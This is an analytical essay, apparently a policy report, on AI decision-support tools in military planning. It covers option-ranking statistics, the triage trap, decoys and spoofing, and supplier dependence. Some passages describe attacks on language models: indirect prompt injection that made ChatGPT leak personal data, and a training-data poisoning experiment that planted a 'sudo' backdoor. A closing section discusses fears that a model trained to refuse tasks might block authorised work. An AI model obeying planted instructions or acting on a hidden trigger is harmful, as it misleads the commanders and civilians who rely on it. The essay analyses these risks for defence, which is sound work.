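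The comparison favoured the software. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the organisers gave people unfamiliar problems and deliberately put them under stress. The company that made the winning tool had also cleaned up every spreadsheet beforehand. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

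The criteria for a good plan matter more here than who won. In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) explain "viable" as meaning, in essence, that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the make-up of the force. Ohlund lists risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routing as the factors the tools considered. "Risk" might conceivably include escalation, but nothing in the Air Force's account suggests that it did. DASH 3 is therefore decent evidence that software can beat stressed people at a well-defined problem, as Goldfarb and Lindsay would predict, but it does not show whether the plans would have served the purpose of a war.

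### The optimiser's curse

Even an objective that includes everything important can mislead, because the scores are only estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that you should expect the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than estimated, even when the estimates have no bias. An option ranks highest partly because it is good and partly because the error in its estimate happened to be favourable.

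The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case, which is again illustrative. Suppose *n* plans are equally good, and each plan's score is its true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*. The best-looking plan will on average seem better than it is by

*s* × *n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*

where φ is the standard bell curve, Φ(*x*) is the chance that a draw from it falls below *x*, and the integral runs over all values of *x*. The φ(*x*) covers one plan having an error of *x*, the power of Φ covers the other *n* − 1 plans all having smaller errors, and the *n* in front is there because any of the plans could be the lucky one. John D. Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* tabulates the average distance between the highest and lowest of *n* draws. By symmetry the exaggeration is half that distance, or about 1.5*s* for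 10 plans and 2.5*s* for 100.

AI matters here because it can produce many options very quickly. In the second DASH experiment, a headquarters took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, though not all ten were viable, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. That is about 300 per problem, and the tools ranked them, as Collins (2026) notes in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*.

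For 300 equally good options, the formula gives an exaggeration of about 2.9*s*. The real figure was surely lower, because some options were better than others and one program's errors tend to be similar. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.75, the exaggeration from selection would fall by half, but any error common to all the scores would remain.

Having more options does not necessarily lead to worse choices. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the optimiser may be choosing perfectly well even when the estimate of what its choice is worth is wrong. The choice makes no difference if all the plans are equally good, and the best plan is usually chosen anyway if they are far apart in value. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their own simulation gives figures for three options. When the true values are equal, the estimate for the chosen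 option is 0.85 standard deviations too high. When each option is three standard deviations better than the next, the overestimate drops to 0.07, and the method picks the best option 98 per cent of the time.

The inflated score does harm when leaders use it to decide something other than which plan is best, such as whether to fight at all. Suppose a government will attack only if it has a plan worth more than 60 points, and every available plan is really worth 50, so it should stay at peace. If the scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10, a staff that drafts three plans has a 40 per cent chance that at least one scores above 60. With ten plans the chance is 82 per cent, and with a hundred it is nearly certain. Considering more plans therefore makes a mistaken attack more likely, even if nobody lies or miscalculates.

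The ranking can also go wrong if some scores are noisier than others. An untried scheme whose score has a large error is more likely to reach the top by luck than a familiar one that the staff understand well.

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the scores by Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with prior knowledge. When the true values and the errors are normally distributed, each score keeps a fraction τ²/(τ² + *s*²) of its distance from the average, where τ is the standard deviation of the plans' true values. If such plans are worth about 50 on average, τ is 5 and *s* is 10, the fraction is one fifth. A plan that scored 65 drops to 53, and the government stays at peace. The method lowers the noisiest scores most, so it also helps with the untried scheme.

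To use it, though, a staff has to know roughly how wrong its scores tend to be. Transport planners can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened, but there is no such record for opening strikes on nuclear powers. The curse is a proven mathematical result, but its size in military planning is unknown because armed forces do not seem to have published comparisons of their tools' scores with later outcomes.

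### Plans that avoid the choice

A staff can also hide a choice without scoring anything. Denzel (2026) wrote *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* as a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, the headquarters for American troops in Japan. Denzel uses "optimisation" loosely, to mean arranging objectives and tasks until a plan looks complete and balanced. Language models are very good at this. When asked for a campaign plan, they produce evenly weighted objectives, matching lines of effort and a full list of tasks.

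Denzel objects that a campaign needs imbalance. Resources run short, so a commander has to decide which objective takes priority, which one suffers and what risk is acceptable. More data will not reveal the answer, because someone in authority has to set the priority. Before AI, writing a coherent plan took so much work that staffs had to dwell on conflicts between objectives. Now it takes almost no effort, and those conflicts can remain in the plan unnoticed. A balanced plan also appeals to anyone worried about their career, because it treats everything as a priority and nobody can be blamed for choosing the wrong one.

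The essay's main example is more encouraging than its warning. Denzel's team, working mostly on classified networks with a version of Claude inside Maven, wanted to define the role of a headquarters that handles military readiness, relations with an ally and government policy at once, under different authorities. Each framework the model produced was tidy, but favoured one role by distorting another. Because new frameworks took so little effort to produce, the planners generated several and examined where each one failed. They concluded that no single framework would work and advised the commander to accept three roles, each with its own missions.

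The tool can hide a conflict, but here it helped the staff find one because of what they did with the drafts. Denzel wants staffs to show commanders several AI-generated framings, with an analysis of where each fails. The evidence for the danger is thinner, because it comes from one experienced planner at a peacetime headquarters. Denzel reports having seen staffs treat coherent AI recommendations as an acceptable substitute for a decision, but does not describe any of those occasions or compare them with planning done by hand.

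### The triage trap

Denzel worries about a plan that conceals a choice from the commander who reads it. Eli Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, is also concerned that software can remove options before a commander sees them. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a targeting screen on which the software highlights one building while aircraft run low on fuel. The software has already filtered out other possible targets, other explanations of the same heat signature and perhaps the option of not striking, which leaves the commander to approve a recommendation rather than choose between options.

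Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias, in which people can see the evidence they discount, and so does not count the Patriot shootdowns as a triage trap. Talbert thinks the disputed reports about Lavender come closer. The distinction is useful because the two problems need different remedies. Teaching officers to be sceptical of what is on the screen will not help them account for evidence that is missing from it.

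Talbert's own example comes from a training exercise in which an AI system searched hotel surveillance feeds for a role-player. The role-player left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise, and the system ranked that feed below others where it had higher confidence in a match. After another sensor suggested that the person had gone, an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised the role-player's uneven walk. Nothing had malfunctioned, but without the second sensor, perhaps nobody would have checked the footage.

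The most important remedy Talbert proposes is a rule about what software must show. For certain decisions, military doctrine should oblige it to present competing hypotheses, alternative targets or explicit uncertainty, even if that takes longer. Talbert adds several safeguards for the moment of decision:

- The person who finds a target should not be the person who authorises the strike. This takes more people and more time, so small units might settle for a short pause or a second check.
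- The software should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first opinion, because people anchor on a number once they have seen it.
- Questioning a target should be as easy as approving it. If it takes five clicks to object and one to agree, people will mostly agree.
- Whoever authorises a strike should first give a one-sentence reason why this target meets the criteria now, and wait if they cannot.

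Talbert acknowledges that some of these steps would be impractical in missile defence, where seconds count. People under pressure will find ways round them, and the one-sentence reason could easily become a stock phrase. Talbert would therefore concentrate the steps on deliberate and strategic strikes, where a mistake is irreversible and a delay of a few minutes is usually acceptable. This seems sensible, though the essay reports no trials of the safeguards, and its main example is an anecdote, which Talbert offers only as an illustration.

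Human staffs filter options too. The headquarters in the second DASH experiment offered three, and any that its officers dismissed in conversation probably went unrecorded. Software can at least keep a list of what it filtered out, which an auditor could read. Even so, the problem is growing, because people still select the targets but increasingly choose from options written by software. Richards and Arrington describe Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026 to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn the results into options within seconds.

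### How much of this is the software's fault?

Human staffs also optimise proxy measures. American commanders in Vietnam used counts of enemy dead to measure progress, and Lindsay observes that military organisations default to measuring their own performance when their goals are ambiguous or contested, as they usually are in war. If a staff would have left escalation out of its plan anyway, software that leaves it out only produces the same omission faster. Blaming the tool requires showing that it displaced someone who would have raised the point.

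Software has an advantage here, because its objective is easier to change than the habits of an army. In the second DASH experiment, a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. But the developers could see at once which recommendations were invalid, and they would have no such quick way to check whether a penalty for escalation was set correctly.

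It is hard to convey intentions to decision-support software. The US Army's experimental planning tool, COA-GPT, lets soldiers draw on a shared map to show what they want, but its programme manager still regards communicating intent to machines as a major scientific hurdle, according to DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. An officer can mark a route of advance on a map much more easily than they can show which actions would frighten a rival government.

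Planners can get some of the benefit without knowing exactly how heavily to penalise escalation. In the example of the three plans, they could rerun the ranking with different penalties for a wider war and report that A is best below 250 points and C above 300. The commander would then only have to say whether the penalty for a war with a nuclear power belongs below or above that range, which few would find difficult. Machines can repeat such calculations far faster than any staff, and Denzel's team did something close to this with its competing frameworks.

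It does require a commander who can make the judgment, and some writers fear that the tools will wear that ability away. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that commanders learn through practice to grasp a whole situation at a glance, an ability the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, and that AI progressively erodes both its development and its use. This is compatible with Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim that judgment is becoming more valuable, since scarcity often makes things more valuable. But the argument is theoretical, and confirming it would require following officers trained with and without the tools for years.

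A more immediate worry is that armed forces will reward speed. In announcing COA-GPT, the Army promised to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. By that standard, a staff that uses the time saved to argue about priorities will look slow. A fairer test would be to give matched staffs the same crisis, some with the software and some without, and have judges who don't know which staffs used it score the plans against the political aim, taking escalation into account. The third DASH experiment already had people and machines working on the same problems, so the main change would be to what the judges score.

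## Can an adversary turn the tools against their users?

The failures described so far happened without enemy action. An adversary can also make a decision-support tool fail, using methods that differ mainly in the access they require. Deceiving the tool with a decoy, such as a plywood missile launcher, requires no access to it. Corrupting a model's training data requires some influence over that data, and shutting the software down requires a way to reach the machines and cables it runs on.

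China's armed forces have built a doctrine around these methods. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes "counter-AI warfare", in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA) aims to attack an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power all at once. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* groups AI's weaknesses into the same three categories, but presents them as no different in kind from existing cyber risks.

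### Decoys, disguise and false signals

An enemy needs only a fair idea of what the other side's sensors detect to build a decoy. The inflatable tanks of the Second World War mostly had to look real on camera. A modern decoy may also have to give off heat and reflect radar like the real thing. Defense One reports that Chinese companies sell full-scale inflatable radar vehicles with remotely controlled moving parts. An enemy can also disguise a real launcher as a lorry or a patch of scrub.

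A force can often expose a decoy by watching it for longer or with another kind of sensor. A launcher that never moves, and that no fuel truck ever visits, is probably fake. But watching takes time, so decoys work best against a force in a hurry.

Researchers have also designed patterns that exploit quirks in a particular model, so that it misses an object any person could see. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, found that many attacks meant to hide objects from military AI are infeasible in real operations. The attacker has to know a great deal about the model and find a practical way to put the pattern in front of it, and older methods of concealment can be cheaper. That knowledge is easier to get, though, if a force uses a commercial model that its enemy can also buy and practise on.

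Spoofing means feeding a sensor a false signal, and a Chinese military drone has been doing it over the South China Sea. Večernji list's *Šokantno otkriće na nebu*, relaying a Reuters investigation, reports that a Wing Loong 2 has made at least 23 flights since August 2025 while broadcasting other aircraft's identity codes. On a public flight-tracking site, it appeared at different times as a Belarusian cargo plane, a British Typhoon fighter and a North Korean airliner. Its operators needed access only to the drone's own transponder, the device that broadcasts an aircraft's identity.

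They also left clues. Analysts associate the drone's call sign with that model, and during one flight the real Belarusian plane was on its way to Tehran. Analysts doubt that the trick would fool military radar or experienced controllers, but they think false identities could confuse automatic identification systems and slow decisions in a crisis. A tool that took in public flight data without comparing it with radar would pass on the false identity.

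### What decoys do to a detector

An example with invented figures shows why decoys are effective. An area contains 100 real missile launchers and 900 other vehicles. A detector flags 90 of the launchers and 18 of the other vehicles, so 90 of its 108 alerts are right, or 83 per cent. The enemy then puts out 200 decoys, and 60 per cent of them fool the detector. This adds 120 false alerts, so only 90 of 228 alerts are right, or 39 per cent.

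| | In the area | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real launchers | 100 | 90 |
| Other vehicles | 900 | 18 |
| Decoys | 200 | 120 |
| Total | 1,200 | 228 |

Only 90 of 228 alerts are now right, or 39 per cent. The software is unchanged. It still finds 90 per cent of launchers and mistakes 2 per cent of ordinary vehicles for launchers. It would pass its developers' acceptance test again, because the test contains no decoys. A commander who still expects 83 per cent of alerts to be right would trust each one about twice as much as they should.

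Suppose the force fires its 100 missiles at alerts chosen at random, and each missile destroys whatever it is aimed at. The force destroys about 83 launchers before the decoys arrive but about 39 afterwards, leaving the other 61 able to fire back.

The jump from 108 alerts to 228 is a useful warning sign, provided the staff know roughly how many launchers the enemy owns. How they should respond is less clear, because a stricter detector would reject more decoys but also miss more launchers. Another sensor may help more. If a heat sensor confirms 90 per cent of the flagged launchers, 20 per cent of the flagged decoys and half of the other flagged vehicles, 114 alerts remain, of which 81 (71 per cent) are real launchers. But if the enemy puts a heater in every decoy and the sensor confirms decoys as often as launchers, that share falls to 41 per cent.

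### Planted information

Anyone with an internet connection can try to mislead a tool that reads public sources. In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that the growing use of AI analysis makes data corruption attractive as a military strategy. In the version carried by Homeland Security Newswire, they note that decision-support tools generally work better with more data. This tempts armed forces to mix what their own sensors and spies collect with commercial and open-source information, which outsiders can reach much more easily. Civilians often use the same data, so an attack meant only to fool a targeting system can harm them too.

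Bresnick and Probasco cite the Chinese ship that American forces nearly boarded after a chatbot combined intercepted communications with open-source information. As far as anyone knows, the data were sound and the chatbot misread them, so the case is an imperfect example of an adversary turning a tool against its users. But it does show that forces can come close to acting on a false claim that has passed through such a tool, and an enemy could try to supply that claim.

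More sources can make a tool harder to deceive if they are independent and someone compares them. For example, a forged cargo record is easier to catch if the tool also has a satellite picture of the ship being loaded. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical chain in which one AI assistant summarises an invented missile strike from an exercise, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The receiving officer sees three consistent products that all come from one fictional event. A news story planted by an adversary could spread through such a chain in the same way.

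Ordinary computer security offers little protection against this. Mary O'Brien, a retired US Air Force general who worked in intelligence and cyber operations, points out in SC Media's *'The Flip'* that security teams check whether somebody has altered a file, not whether its contents were true to begin with. She cites a company she advises, which counted 37,000 pieces of AI-generated or manipulated content in the first week of the recent escalation with Iran. The content was meant to influence people, but a tool that monitors social media would have collected it too.

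Yet O'Brien spent years arguing for the use of public information in classified analysis. In Kabul in 2014, she used a Twitter feed to locate an explosion and get early casualty estimates while official channels still had no information. Excluding public sources would make a force harder to fool but slower to learn what was happening.

Planted text has reached chatbots. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes the Pravda network, a set of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to get AI models to repeat Russian propaganda. Researchers at the Atlantic Council later found popular chatbots citing the network's sites. Those chatbots were civilian products, but the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal also offers commercial models.

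Language models are also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page. A model that reads the text may follow them. In one experiment, ChatGPT leaked personal data from a Google Drive account this way. The attacker only has to place the document among the material the model will read. Defenders who keep a record of the model's actions may notice it doing something nobody asked for.

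China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) shares this exposure with American forces. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found PLA procurement requests for decision-support systems that would use open-source data for strategic decisions. The PLA sees such tools as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps, which suggests that its officers may be poorly placed to catch the tools' errors.

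### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a system learns from so that it later gives wrong answers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and its partner agencies warn in joint guidance that an attacker who can change the data can change the model's decision rules. Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS, 2026) calls poisoning a "major strategic vulnerability". Unlike propaganda, which works only on people who see it, poisoned data can affect an officer who sees only the output of a tool that learned from it. This explains well how an error might escape notice, but it is not evidence that such an error has changed the course of a war.

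In the best-known experiment, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute added documents to a language model's training data that taught it to produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger word "sudo". This kind of hidden rule is called a backdoor. About 250 documents were enough regardless of the model's size, which surprised people who had assumed a larger model would need more.

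The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is easy to spot. An enemy would gain more from a backdoor that made a model play down a particular threat, and the experiment does not show that 250 documents would be enough for that.

The access an attacker needs to poison a model depends on where its training data come from. For a public language model, it may be enough to publish web pages and hope that the developer collects them. Poisoning a detector that learns from classified drone footage would normally take an insider, a compromised contractor or a tampered model from a supplier.

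An adversary can also influence the training data without tampering with the files. Bharat Patel, who worked on AI projects for the US Army, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Data is the Hard Part* that Project Maven's early models performed badly because much of the footage contained no relevant targets, and that developers had to keep collecting new examples. An enemy who knows this can control what the cameras record. For example, it could park its launchers under one kind of netting for years, then change the netting on the first day of a war.

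A backdoor is hard to find by ordinary testing, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Defenders can record where each batch of data came from, compare the model's outputs with those of a model trained on separate data, and investigate any differences. IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, has a programme called TrojAI for detecting backdoors.

### Networks, data centres and power

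An enemy can also try to stop the tool from working. PLA writers distinguish "hard kill", meaning missile or cyber attacks on data centres and links, from "soft kill", which floods the battlefield with electromagnetic noise to tie up computers and delay decisions. Hard kill requires a weapon in range or a way into the network, while soft kill requires powerful transmitters close enough to be effective. Undersea cables and electricity supplies are also possible targets because data centres depend on them.

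The defender will usually notice an outage at once. Saturation is harder to recognise because the software may at first only seem slow. In both cases users lose advice, which is generally safer than receiving false advice. Losing it is still serious for a headquarters that has retired its older systems, as users of Maven have done.

Armed forces do not own much of the infrastructure they would need to protect. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026) notes that much of the computing and telecommunications infrastructure behind modern command systems is in civilian hands and outside defence ministries' direct control. An attack on it could therefore also affect hospitals and banks, and armed forces would have to wait for a company to repair the damage.

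### Evidence from laboratories, exercises and war

Most exact figures on attacks against AI come from laboratories, where researchers choose the model, the data and the trigger. Exercises are closer to real use. Defense One describes one at Zhurihe, a PLA training ground in the Gobi Desert, in which the Blue force fired a night barrage meant to destroy the Red force's artillery. The barrage seemed to work, but as Blue started to move its guns, exercise control called a halt and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half of its own fire units.

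The Red commander had covered the range with decoy guns and false troop signatures. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting misidentified them as real. When Blue fired at them, it wasted shells and also revealed where its own guns were.

The explanation comes from the winning commander, whose army wants its troops to take deception seriously. It is also unclear which mistakes came from the software and which from the sensors and officers, so a targeting staff using older methods might have fallen for the same trick. A smaller American test provides clearer evidence about the software. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how eight marines tried to approach a detection system trained to recognise people walking. Some somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree, and the system missed them all.

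Deception is common in war, but few cases are known for certain to have targeted AI. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls that the first task at a command post in Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, was to make a fake radio call, because the Russians were listening. Ukraine has also drawn Russian cruise missile strikes with wooden copies of its American rocket launchers. Either trick could have fooled people who weren't using AI.

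Russia has laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane. Moore was describing the effect on the models, and did not say that the tyres had saved a bomber.

Attacks on networks are better documented in wartime. In February 2022, as the invasion of Ukraine began, Russian hackers attacked a commercial satellite network that Ukrainian forces used, disabling thousands of modems in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The attack did not involve AI, but a similar one could cut a headquarters off from its decision-support software.

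No armed force appears to have published a case in which an enemy changed an important decision by corrupting or deceiving its decision-support software. The wartime evidence shows that opponents have the motive and many of the means to do this, but not how often they succeed.

### What RAND Europe found

*Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a report by the research institute RAND Europe for the British Foreign Office, examines how such attacks could affect relations between states. Existing research mostly considers the effects of military AI that works and pays little attention to what happens when somebody disrupts it. The researchers analysed five scenarios to illustrate the range of possible consequences of attacks on AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure. Scenarios can show how one event might lead to another, but not how likely the sequence is.

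One finding is that Britain's defences become less credible if adversaries and allies believe its AI systems are easy to attack, even if that belief is wrong. An ally might hesitate to act on a British warning, or a rival might risk a provocation it would otherwise have avoided. This complicates RAND's recommendation to share information about incidents with allies, because sharing also draws attention to the weakness. Keeping incidents secret is not obviously better, since the attacker already knows what worked.

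RAND also found that attacks on AI may shift the offence-defence balance towards offence. The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* gives two possible reasons. Attacking such a system often takes less expertise than building it, and making it more resilient often reduces its performance. A state that could blind its rival's tools for a few hours would also gain most by doing so at the start of a war.

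But deception can favour the side under attack. At Zhurihe, the force that fired first lost because it had fired at decoys. If decoys protect enough launchers to guarantee retaliation, a first strike becomes less tempting. So the finding is more convincing for cyber attacks on warning and command systems than for decoys. RAND itself says only that adversarial AI "may" have this effect.

The most serious implications are for nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures used to warn of a nuclear attack and to order or restrain the use of nuclear weapons. Some satellites, radars and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, which specialists call entanglement. RAND concludes that this increases the risk of an accidental attack on nuclear systems.

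A navy that corrupts a satellite feed to hide its ships could cause inadvertent escalation if the feed also supports missile warning, because the enemy may think that a nuclear strike is coming. An air force could do the same by bombing a radar without knowing that it also warns of nuclear attack. RAND's *Inadvertent nuclear escalation risks in NATO’s conventional deterrence of Russia*, a separate project, starts from the same problem, which is that modern surveillance and command networks are too complex for anyone to easily tell conventional actions from nuclear ones.

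### Telling an attack from a malfunction

RAND's remaining findings are about identifying attacks and who carried them out. AI models are fragile, so headquarters staff may not be able to tell whether a sudden drop in performance is an ordinary malfunction or the result of a deliberate attack. Even if they are sure it was an attack, they may not know who was responsible, and the number of possible attackers is growing as the techniques spread to non-state groups.

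Careless data entry can leave much the same traces as sabotage. The U.S. Army's *Dirty Data* examines the working hours that soldiers record in the service's logistics system. Many entries are close to zero and a few are enormous, so the totals look plausible even though the records are useless for analysis. Soldiers had little reason to enter the hours carefully, because they rarely used the results.

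How people interpret a fault depends heavily on what they already expect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tool's accuracy drops sharply in 20 per cent of ordinary weeks, because of weather, a software update or careless data entry, and that it always drops in a week when somebody attacks it. In peacetime the staff put the chance of an attack in any given week at 1 per cent. If accuracy drops, the chance that they are under attack is

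0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.20) ≈ 5 per cent.

In a crisis, the staff put the weekly chance of an attack at 20 per cent, and the same calculation gives a 56 per cent chance that an enemy caused the symptoms, although the symptoms themselves are identical. If they wrongly blame an enemy, their government may retaliate for an attack that never happened. The opposite mistake, more likely in peacetime, is to dismiss a real attack as a glitch and go on using a corrupted tool.

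A drop in accuracy would be stronger evidence of an attack if the tool were more reliable. If its accuracy dropped in only 2 per cent of ordinary weeks, a drop during the crisis would mean a 93 per cent chance of an attack. A staff that has never measured how often its tool fails in normal use cannot calculate that chance.

Independent checks can expose a false warning quickly. On 9 November 1979, a recorded missile-attack scenario was mistakenly sent beyond the headquarters of North American air defence, and fighters took off in response. According to Eurasia Review, built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, before any nuclear unit had raised its alert level. The checks worked because the error had not corrupted every source the staff could consult. An attacker who corrupted a shared database might leave staff with no clean source to check against.

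RAND recommends that governments agree on red lines, prepare responses and set up channels for talking to adversaries about such incidents. A call to the other government could help after an accidental fault, but it would help less after a real attack, because the attacker would deny responsibility just as an innocent government would.

### Whether defenders can keep up

Burdette and colleagues (2026), American researchers at RAND, take a more reassuring view of these weaknesses in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. They consider how AI might change four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They call their assessment preliminary, and it is more a framework for argument than a test of particular tools.

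Neither the forces trying to hide nor those trying to find them are likely to gain a lasting advantage. AI will probably improve finding by quickly combining data from many sensors, but armed forces can respond with better deception, which AI can help coordinate, and the finders will then adapt. TechRadar's *AI system could make stealth fighter heat signatures easier to detect* reports that flares failed to fool a Chinese model that recognises aircraft by the heat of their engines. The tests were done in a laboratory with simulated data, and pilots would presumably change their decoys once they knew about the model.

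If this is right, an army should not expect its detectors to stay as accurate as when it bought them, or assume that one successful deception makes them worthless. The danger is greatest when one side has changed its methods and the other has not yet noticed, a period that might last for the whole of a short war.

According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, Burdette and colleagues also expect AI to help cyber defence. Defenders now struggle with the scale and speed of their task. AI could ease both problems and make military networks more resilient in the long term, though attackers will always keep some ability to get in. Sulmeyer (2026) is less optimistic in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, arguing that a shortage of human experts has been the main limit on what cyber attacks can achieve strategically and that AI is removing that limit.

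Both could be right, because AI relieves the shortage of experts for attackers and defenders alike. Much depends on how fast each side can act on the flaws its software finds. An attacker needs only one flaw that still works, while a defender may have to repair thousands of machines, some of them on ships at sea. It is quite possible that attackers will have the advantage for the next few years, even if defenders eventually gain more.

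Better cyber defence would not stop the simplest attacks, because a picture of a plywood launcher or a false news story can pass through a perfectly secure network. Defense One proposes giving the opposing side in every major exercise its own AI-enabled reconnaissance and deception equipment, and mixing real and fake targets. Commanders could then measure how often their alerts are right when someone is trying to fool them.

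## Does reliance on a few companies and models create a weakness?

Armed forces get their most capable language models from a handful of companies, which sell similar models to businesses and the public. This could cause problems even if no enemy attacks the software. A supplier might withdraw, alter or restrict a tool that commanders rely on. A rival might study or copy the public version of a model and so predict the advice an opponent receives. Staffs that all use one model might also share its blind spots, a problem known as monoculture. These risks should be assessed separately, partly because a remedy for one can make another worse.

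### The dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. In 2025 they also began using Claude Gov, versions of the model for national security work. Claude was the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud until early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*.

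The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a largely undisputed history of the disagreement between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible.

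The Pentagon argued that the government, not a company, decides how the military fights. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic and the DoW*, said the Pentagon "can't trust a system a private company can switch off at any moment". The America First Policy Institute argues more carefully, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that a supplier that can withhold, alter or set conditions on access creates an operational risk, even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

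Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, also made two specific complaints. He said Anthropic had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. That would work poorly during a missile attack, though it would have applied only to the two restricted uses. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

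On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws, and the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude. Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".

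Anthropic sued in two courts. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), its lawyer Kelly Dunbar argued that the Pentagon could simply stop buying Claude if it did not trust the model. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, replied that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" and that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly.

### What the courts decided

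On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that the law in question covers only an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system.

Lin's technical findings matter more for armed forces. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, or see what users type. A deployed model does not change by itself, and an upgrade means installing a newly trained one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first. The two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and based its case on whether it could trust the company.

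On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Katsas saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but its motives did not matter. He wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also accepted that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses one by one.

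Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive because it is listed with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". The majority's reading is broad. National Law Review points out that it could cover any software company that can cut off a customer who has not paid or send out an update.

The two rulings concern different laws and focus on different kinds of control. Lin looked mainly at what a supplier can do to a model after delivering it, while the majority looked mainly at how the supplier trains it. On the public evidence, Anthropic had a great deal of control over Claude's training but almost none over the model after delivery. Fears that the company would switch off a classified copy during a battle were therefore unrealistic, but the model's training might lead it to refuse a request at a bad moment.

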